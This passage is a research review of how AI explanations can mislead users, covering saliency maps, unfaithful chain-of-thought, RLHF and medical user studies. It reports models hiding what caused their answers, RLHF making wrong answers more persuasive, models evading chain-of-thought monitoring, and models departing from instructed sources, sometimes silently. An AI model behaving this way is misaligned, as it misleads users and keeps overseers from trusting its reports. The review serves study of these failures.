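Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they had encountered explanation methods at work that contradicted each other. The researchers found no principled way in which practitioners resolved these contradictions.

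### Heat maps

A heat map applies a similar idea to pixels. *Chester* (2019), a chest X-ray tool, calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the AI's score for a disease, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. These can lie next to a nodule as well as on it, because the surrounding area affects how much the nodule adds to the score. Another common method, class activation mapping, uses a late stage of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid. The software then enlarges the result to fit the X-ray, which makes the coloured patch blurry.

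Even a well-placed patch shows only which part of the image influenced the score. A patch over the lower left lung could indicate pneumonia, fluid, a tumour or an old scar, and the doctor has to guess how the AI interpreted it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that in some common network designs, a class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the disease score, so the patch is not separate evidence for that score.

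Chapagai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on X-rays from one American hospital and tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, they compared the hottest point of each network's heat map with the area that radiologists had outlined. The point fell inside that area 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

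The researchers also tested whether a sensible-looking map indicated a correct answer, by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. At the original hospital, this measure was almost useless for telling correct disease flags from false ones. For one network, it scored 0.484, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the AI's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, the measure was somewhat informative for that network, but still less so than confidence. A radiologist might judge a map more finely by checking whether the patch covers the abnormality and not just the chest.

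Different methods also produced conflicting maps, and which method differed most from the others depended on the network. In one network, LIME's concentration on the chest agreed poorly with that of the other two methods. In the other, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, but Grad-CAM, a form of class activation mapping, differed from both.

### Reasons written by language models

Even when a language model writes out its reasoning as it works, the written steps need not match the computation. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The network combined an approximate sum with memorized number patterns, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. A written explanation presents a single sequence of steps, although many calculations run in parallel inside such a network.

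In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought leaves out causes of its answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness.

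Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement explain the difference, so these percentages depend heavily on the test. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

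Many users see only the final answer and its justification, not the reasoning before it. Young searched the reasoning and the answers for words related to the hints, which is a rougher measure. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) planted hints in 100 medical exam questions. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. A model may have good reason to believe a user who says outright which answer is correct, and that could excuse following the hint, but the explanation should still mention it.

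Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can omit a hint and still report part of the real reasoning. In some of the small models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed a different test of faithfulness. When they sampled 16 explanations per question from one model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90%, though extra samples helped little with hints hidden in metadata or formatting. This is a fair objection to calling every explanation that omits a hint false. But a user normally reads only one explanation, and if it omits a cause, the user won't learn of that cause from it, whether researchers call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

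Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. A model might answer yes when asked whether X is larger than Y, then yes again when asked whether Y is larger than X, with reasons for each answer. At least one set of reasons must be wrong.

In another test, researchers remove a detail that the model cited as a reason for its answer, then ask the question again. Afolabi and colleagues found that this changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found a rate of 23.3% with six other models on 150 medical exam questions. In one case, GPT-4o-mini cited both a newborn's facial features and its heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed the answer.

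These low figures probably overstate the problem. If a cloudy lung and a high white cell count would each be enough for a diagnosis, removing only one would not change the answer, even if the AI used both. Bolla and colleagues also found that removals changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% against 39.8%), which they attribute to models reaching right answers by shortcuts and justifying them afterwards. The difference may have a simpler cause, since removals mattered most on questions where the model's answer already varied when the researchers repeated the question, and such an answer may change after any edit.

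### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. This improves answers as long as people can tell good ones from bad. If they can't, it also rewards answers that merely look good.

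Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training on human feedback affected people's ability to spot wrong answers, using two models that were small for the time. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. In one version of the reading task, training raised approval by 6.0 percentage points but barely changed correctness. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

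Training made the mistakes in the model's arguments harder to spot. Before training, the model might start an argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Its programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. A model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. With more time, evaluators might have caught more errors.

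Later work also links training to omitted reasons. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. A further experiment suggested that models trained to predict human preferences make responses less faithful. Rewarding the chain of thought itself can also make it misleading. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers included monitoring of the reasoning in the reward, and models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing harmful strategies.

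Training can also lead a model to replace the user's task with another one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source document. It found that 65.1% of the reasoning chains from a Claude Sonnet model included an argument that the source was misinformation, after which the model departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning that it had done so. Claude's reasoning looks responsible, and a reader who doesn't know the original instruction would have no reason to object.

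### Explanations built to deceive

A company can hide what its model relies on by choosing what its explanations show. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicted which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. It used race and gender, which the law students in the experiment had said it should not use. They then built an explanation that left out both and instead cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered relevant.

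Of the students who saw the model's real rules, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the doctored explanation. Only 41 students took part, divided among four groups, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The doctored explanation gave the same prediction as the model for 98.2% of defendants, but this figure compares only their outputs, not the factors behind them. If everyone in one neighbourhood belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the next belongs to another, a rule based on address gives the same predictions as a rule based on ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect agreement can hide the model's use of a forbidden factor in this way. This can also happen by accident when a method designed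 only to maximise agreement picks the wrong one of two related factors.

### Which errors a user can see

Some errors are visible in the text of an explanation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without comment. An attentive reader can catch this without access to the model. Training a model for approval can remove such inconsistencies but leave the underlying errors, so a consistent argument is weak evidence that the answer is right.

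Only someone who has the facts of a case can spot a false statement about it. A doctor can check a white cell count against the patient's record, and a radiologist can see that a heat map highlights healthy tissue. A patient reading the same explanation at home may have neither the record nor the training. Checking an explanation against the facts also takes time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about it.

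If an explanation gives true and relevant reasons but omits the real cause, the user cannot detect the omission by reading it, because the text is consistent and every statement matches the record. This applies to planted hints, to the mark from the portable X-ray machine and to the hidden use of race in bail predictions. A user who can rerun the AI can change a factor and see whether the answer changes, but they must first suspect that factor. Misleading factor weights are just as hard to spot, because a user who compares LIME with SHAP may see that they disagree but not which one to believe. According to Barez and colleagues, finding shortcuts like those the network used to add 36 and 59 requires access to its internal computations, which a doctor or loan officer using a commercial system will rarely have.

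## Wrong advice made convincing by its explanation

Suppose the feverish patient has pneumonia but the AI displays "bronchitis". A doctor who sees only that word may question it because of the high white cell count. If the AI adds that the patient has coughed for a week, has no chest pain and is otherwise healthy, the doctor has an argument for bronchitis. These statements may all be true, and they make the wrong diagnosis look as if somebody has checked it.

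People often call an AI a "black box" when users can't see how it works, and designers add explanations to show them. Researchers call it the "white box paradox" when an explanation that should help users catch a wrong answer instead makes them more likely to accept it.

### When a convincing argument counts as evidence

Doctors are sometimes right to trust an AI's answer more when its explanation is convincing. If 80% of the AI's right answers come with a convincing explanation but only 40% of its wrong answers do, a convincing explanation doubles the odds that the answer is right. If the share is 80% for both, a convincing explanation doesn't change the odds, and a doctor who trusts the answer more because of it becomes too confident.

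People tend to hesitate and hedge when they explain something they are unsure of, so listeners have some reason to trust a fluent account. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that language models write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while doctors respond as they would to a colleague. In their model, a doctor chooses among five options, and

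belief in the AI's answer = p·μ·ψ / (p·μ·ψ + (1 − p)·(1 − μ)/4)

Here p is the probability the doctor gave that answer beforehand, μ is the AI's accuracy, and ψ is the extra weight the doctor gives the answer because of its explanation. The 4 appears because the model spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other four options. Suppose the doctor gave bronchitis a 10% chance, and an AI that is right 73% of the time suggests it. Without an explanation, ψ is 1 and the doctor's belief should rise to 55%. If a persuasive paragraph makes ψ equal to 2, it rises to 71%, whether or not the patient has bronchitis.

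Explanations of wrong advice aren't always as fluent as explanations of right advice, although the comparison assumes they are. For example, Wen and colleagues' model gave inconsistent arguments before it was trained on human approval. A doctor may also notice that the argument for bronchitis ignores the cloudy X-ray, while a patient at home can only judge how well the argument reads.

### What the reasons add to the advice

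To measure the effect of an explanation, an experimenter has to give everyone the same advice but only some of them the reasons. Khanna and colleagues did this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 patients, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, once before and once after seeing a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, and the students were right on 61.7% in a warm-up round without AI. The table shows the average probability students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

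| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations thus raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right far more often than wrong, they still raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. Explanations can therefore help overall despite the paradox, but they do harm in the cases that most need a human check.

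In terms of RAIR and RSR, explanations helped students accept corrections but made it harder for them to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. Students who initially favoured a wrong drug and then received right advice ended up giving the right drug 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one. Students who initially favoured the right drug and then received wrong advice ended up giving it 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Wrong advice did considerable damage even without an explanation, since all the students in this second group had first put the right drug ahead of the other four.

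Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate students must have believed the AI to be, given how far they changed their minds. When the advice was right, students who saw explanations behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, about 15 points above its actual accuracy. Those who saw no explanation behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, so most of the excess trust did not come from the explanations. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 79.2% with explanations and 75.8% without.

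Half of the students saw percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Designers often suggest this to keep users cautious. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the percentages made explanations more dangerous, because explanations lowered accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without. The difference between those two drops could easily be chance. Students who saw both percentages and an explanation also did better on wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation and an explanation (11.6% against 7.3%), although they did worse on right advice (91.7% against 95.6%). The percentages seem to have made students less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

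One remedy would be to show explanations only when the AI is very confident. In a simulation based on the same data, Khanna and colleagues estimate that this would achieve 70% of the largest possible benefit, compared with 52% for explaining every recommendation. It would work only if the AI's confidence reliably predicted its errors, and nobody has tested it on new users.

### Laypeople judging moles

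*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in experiments with laypeople and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026. In the lay experiment, 623 participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them.

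One group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Other groups saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Everyone judged each photograph with and without the AI. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI's help.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
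|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Without exception, the displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if the displays differed only in how strongly they pushed people towards the AI's answer, and none helped people tell good advice from bad. The AI was right five times out of six, so the display that pushed hardest produced the best average accuracy. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's own 83.3%, and most of the improvement came on harmless moles.

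The prediction alone accounts for 14.6 of the 21.1 points that people lost with written explanations. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate that people lost an extra 4.8 points on wrong predictions because of the written explanations, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 9.3. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the size of the extra harm is uncertain.

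A separate network made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote reasons to support them afterwards, so its explanations could not show why the network had chosen an answer. In one case, the network misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. The explanation listed the mole's colour, border and mismatched halves as evidence, all of which doctors do check. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in such explanations. More often, GPT-4V treated an ambiguous feature as if it clearly met the medical criterion.

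Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, laypeople followed it more with a written explanation than with a heat map or similar photographs. The difference was clearest where the dermatologists had rated the explanation poor. The laypeople could not see what was wrong with the text. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author, Orson Xu, said that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. They may then arrive at a clinic convinced of a wrong diagnosis.

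### Whether expertise protects

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 34 skin conditions shown in photographs. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall, and its wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

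The physicians may have been less vigilant than that suggests. Someone who is right in only one case out of nine has little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but the score doesn't change. The physicians also passed over much of the good advice. The AI was right in roughly four cases out of five, yet with its help their first choice was right only about a third of the time. Part of their resistance to errors may have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

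The researchers tried to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were correct only on cases the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 13. This measure also confuses deference with ignorance, because a student who knows less will fail on the AI's hardest cases even without following it. It works better for the laypeople, who had only two options, so if they and the AI were both wrong on a case, they had given the same answer. Deferential laypeople had been right 65.8% of the time on their own, compared with 72.5% for the others, so the people with most to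 gain from the AI were also the most likely to adopt its wrong answers.

Zewe also reports that physicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Their average was 8.1 points higher than with written explanations, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in this sample (p = 0.268). With written explanations, however, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without the AI.

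Half of the participants in each group saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Xu told Columbia DBMI that this made people more deferential, and that the effect was particularly strong for physicians who saw a written explanation first. In that group, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than among those who had answered first. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and display, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Among laypeople, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. Seeing the AI's answer first may well make people less independent, but these experiments are only modest evidence for it.

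Wrong suggestions that appear to come from an AI can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The drop in accuracy was more than a third smaller for the very experienced radiologists, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

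Training in the use of AI has not removed the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

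Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the errors.

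The trial can't show how much of the harm from flawed advice came from the explanation, because the comparison group saw good recommendations and nobody saw a wrong diagnosis without ChatGPT's reasoning. Qazi and colleagues later tested warnings as a remedy.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did separate the two in an earlier *JAMA* study, using images instead of words. They asked 457 clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, and showed some of them predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 points with a heat map, a difference that could easily be chance. Heat maps also made little difference to Xu and colleagues' lay participants. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than the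 bare prediction did. A heat map contains no argument, which may be why it does less than a written explanation to persuade people of a wrong answer.

Explanations have sometimes helped experts on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* also reports a positive result, in radiology.

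Expertise may protect people from wrong advice only if they are confident enough in it to disagree. A doctor who is open to correction is also easier to mislead. In an exploratory analysis by Khanna and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the performance of students who were good at the task but appropriately uncertain about their answers by 12.4 points, a far larger drop than for the average student. The students who gained most overall were weak at the task and overconfident in their wrong answers.

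### False labels with reasons attached

Outside medicine, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to support false claims. The researchers asked 589 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, how true statements seemed. An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and people could change their rating. The researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason for it.

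GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations. To get deceptive ones, the researchers gave it a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is false because", or gave it a false headline and asked why it was true. They selected the most relevant and least repetitive results, so the experiment tested good examples of deceptive explanations.

A wrong label without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a reason lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the reason added a little under half the effect of the label alone. The proportion was almost the same in the raw figures for laypeople judging moles, where the written explanation added 6.5 points to a loss of 14.6. The match may be a coincidence, but in both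 experiments the wrong answer itself caused most of the harm.

The study's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations may have seemed more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the truth, so deceptive explanations could shift ratings further even if the explanations were no better written. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

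People who did well on a test of whether they question their first thought were no better protected. Those who said they trusted AI more believed wrong labels more, but adding a reason affected them no more than it affected others. Logical structure made more difference. Participants found explanations less credible when they would not support the label even if true. Danry and colleagues conclude that schools should teach people to spot faulty logic.

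That would help with arguments whose conclusion doesn't follow, but many deceptive explanations have a different fault. In one of the paper's examples, an AI defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by describing freeze-drying and chromatography. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that they cause significant emissions. A reader needs to know about emissions to see the problem. Newer models also make fewer elementary mistakes in logic than GPT-3, which is years out of date, so this clue is probably becoming rarer.

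### Narrative and persuasive explanations

Many decisions have no laboratory test or official answer to show who was right. One is the first screening of competition entries, which Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects with a social purpose, supplied 48 entries on health equity. According to a UMass seminar notice, the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and others saw the same recommendations with a written rationale.

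Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than people without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding a rationale increased agreement further but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did. Agreement was highest when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that evaluators took coherence as a sign of sound judgement. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by members of the same team, found that AI-written rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

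The team's 2025 paper reported that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than people managed alone. But a newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported that bare recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not. It also reported that evaluators who read rationales were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong, and rejected more entries that an expert panel would have passed. The researchers attribute this to people reading the rationale instead of checking the entry. Similarly, in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, people made less use of what only they knew once they saw the AI's reasoning.

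The "right" answer here is a panel's opinion, and an evaluator who disagrees with it about an unusual project is not necessarily mistaken. But the same standard applied to all three groups, so it can't explain why the rationales increased agreement with the AI without improving the decisions.

If fluent explanations make wrong advice convincing, more persuasive explanations should make it even more convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. One group saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

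None of the explanations changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, but the increase was significant only for the neutral ones. It was of borderline significance for the mildly persuasive explanations and smaller for the extreme ones, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. Participants also took longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations.

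In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance came on wrong predictions, which can cancel the accuracy gain expected from relying more on a fairly good AI. If an AI is right 70% of the time in a yes/no task, following its right answers 3 percentage points more often adds 2.1 points to accuracy, and following its wrong answers 7 points more often removes the same amount. Participants who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to ignore it. Those who read explanations were worse at this, even though they learned the correct answer after every case, which should have made it easier to notice that a well-argued prediction could be wrong.

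AI systems that judge other systems' answers have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them an image, a question and a proposed answer. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect. Generic text that did not support the answer did not produce this shift, so the models were responding to the argument and not just to the extra text. With explanations, the models also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points and would have given little warning that they were missing more errors.

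## Right advice with wrong reasons

An AI can also support a right answer with a false reason. For example, it may correctly diagnose the feverish patient's pneumonia but describe the clear upper right lung as cloudy. A doctor who accepts the advice treats the patient correctly. Later tests confirm the diagnosis, so a hospital that compares diagnoses with outcomes finds no error.

A medical student who believes a wrong explanation for a correct diagnosis may learn to read healthy lung tissue as cloudy. This does no harm while the AI keeps supplying right answers, but the student may later work without it and see the same pattern in a healthy patient. Confirming the diagnosis makes the false lesson more convincing because it seems to confirm the reason too. People can also pick up errors from wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite a medical experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people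 adopted an AI's mistakes. Checking the AI's answers would reveal those mistakes, but it would not reveal a wrong reason behind a right answer.

Users may not notice when correct advice comes with a flawed explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research in which most people who saw a flawed explanation of a correct decision tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. Users who do notice the flaw may reject the correct decision along with the explanation.

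### An experiment on building styles

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues tested how people make decisions with an AI's help and what they can do afterwards without it. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Most people know little about architectural styles, much as patients who consult a chatbot tend to know little about medicine. Participants first read a short description of each style. Art Deco facades, for example, often have angular, upward-pointing lines, while Georgian ones are symmetrical and use brick, stone or wood.

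The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to each of four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw the AI's answers, which were always right, with either no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with any AI support their group received, then another six alone.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. To get incorrect ones, the researchers told it to mislead people with reasons that used real elements of the picture but did not fit its answer. In one case, it cited strong vertical lines and geometric forms as evidence of a building's Georgian style, though these are signs of Art Deco. Someone who learned this rule might later mistake an Art Deco building for a Georgian one.

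The table shows the percentage of buildings that each group classified correctly. Guessing would score 33%.

| Group | Alone, before | With support | Alone, afterwards | Change from before to afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | +13.7 |
| Correct explanations | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | +13.7 |
| Incorrect explanations | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | +11.2 |

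People working with the AI's help did worse when its explanations were incorrect than when they were correct (p = 0.021). The advice in these groups was always right, so every mistake came from rejecting it, which is under-reliance. People rejected the advice 14.0% of the time when the explanations were incorrect, 7.5% when they were correct and 12.1% when there was no explanation. The difference between incorrect explanations and no explanation could easily be chance.

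People who read incorrect explanations found the task more demanding than those who read correct ones, perhaps because they struggled to match the reasons to the buildings. They did not seem to blame the AI, since their trust in it averaged 47.1%, compared with 48.8% for people who read correct explanations and 44.7% for people who saw only the advice.

### Is there a misinformation effect?

When they later worked without the AI, people who had read incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points lower than those who had read correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task on their own. They call this a "misinformation effect", a term psychologists use when false information distorts a person's memory of an event.

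The statistical evidence for this is weak. The difference has a p-value of 0.085 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers treated p-values below 0.1 as significant, but the more common threshold is 0.05. They also used a one-sided test, which could detect only harm and gives a lower p-value than a test for a difference in either direction.

The group that read correct explanations also started ahead of the group that read incorrect ones. It got 16 more judgements right in the opening test, before anyone saw the AI, and 22 more in the final test (174 against 152, out of 240 each). The early lead arose by chance, since the researchers assigned people to groups at random. It may also account for part of the gap that appeared while people had the AI's support.

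The difference nearly disappears when measured as improvement. People gained 13.7 points with correct explanations, 13.7 with advice only and 11.2 with incorrect explanations. These gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.97 for incorrect explanations against either of the others). The gain with incorrect explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points smaller to 12 points larger than the gain with correct ones.

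But comparing gains may overcorrect for the early lead. Six photographs measure skill only roughly, so part of that lead was probably luck in which pictures people saw, and that luck would not carry over to the final test. A reasonable estimate of the difference is between 2.5 points (the difference in gains) and 9.2 points (the difference in final scores). The experiment was too small to narrow this range or to rule out no difference.

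Comparing incorrect explanations with no explanation is a better test of harm than comparing them with correct ones, because even a reliable difference between correct and incorrect explanations might only mean that the correct ones helped. Final scores were 63.3% with incorrect explanations and 65.4% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.356). People who had read incorrect explanations also finished 12 points ahead of those who had never had an AI.

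Participants probably improved because the advice itself was right. Twelve correctly labelled photographs can teach someone a good deal about architecture, whatever the accompanying text says. Participants could also reopen the style descriptions while they worked, and the incorrect explanations contained some truth. The one about strong vertical lines also mentioned symmetrical windows and brickwork, which are signs of Georgian buildings. Explanations without any true content might have done more damage.

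The best evidence for a misinformation effect comes from the descriptions of each style that people wrote in their own words at the end. A language model scored these for correctness. People who had read incorrect explanations averaged 54.6%, compared with 60.0% for those who had read correct ones, 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice and 57.2% for those without AI. The group with incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than the advice-only group (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than the group with correct explanations (p = 0.104) or the group without AI (p = 0.241).

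This result suggests that false reasons left people with a poorer understanding than right answers alone. But nobody wrote descriptions before the AI appeared, so the groups may have differed from the start. The language model also graded the answers against the introductory descriptions, and an answer that closely echoed them scored 4.33 out of 5. The scores therefore partly reflect how well people remembered the introduction.

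The experiment supports the conclusion that people can learn from right advice even when it comes with false reasons. It only suggests that the false reasons make them learn less or understand the subject worse, but some later researchers have repeated the stronger claim that it showed this. For instance, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says the experiment found that incorrect explanations impaired how well people later performed on their own.

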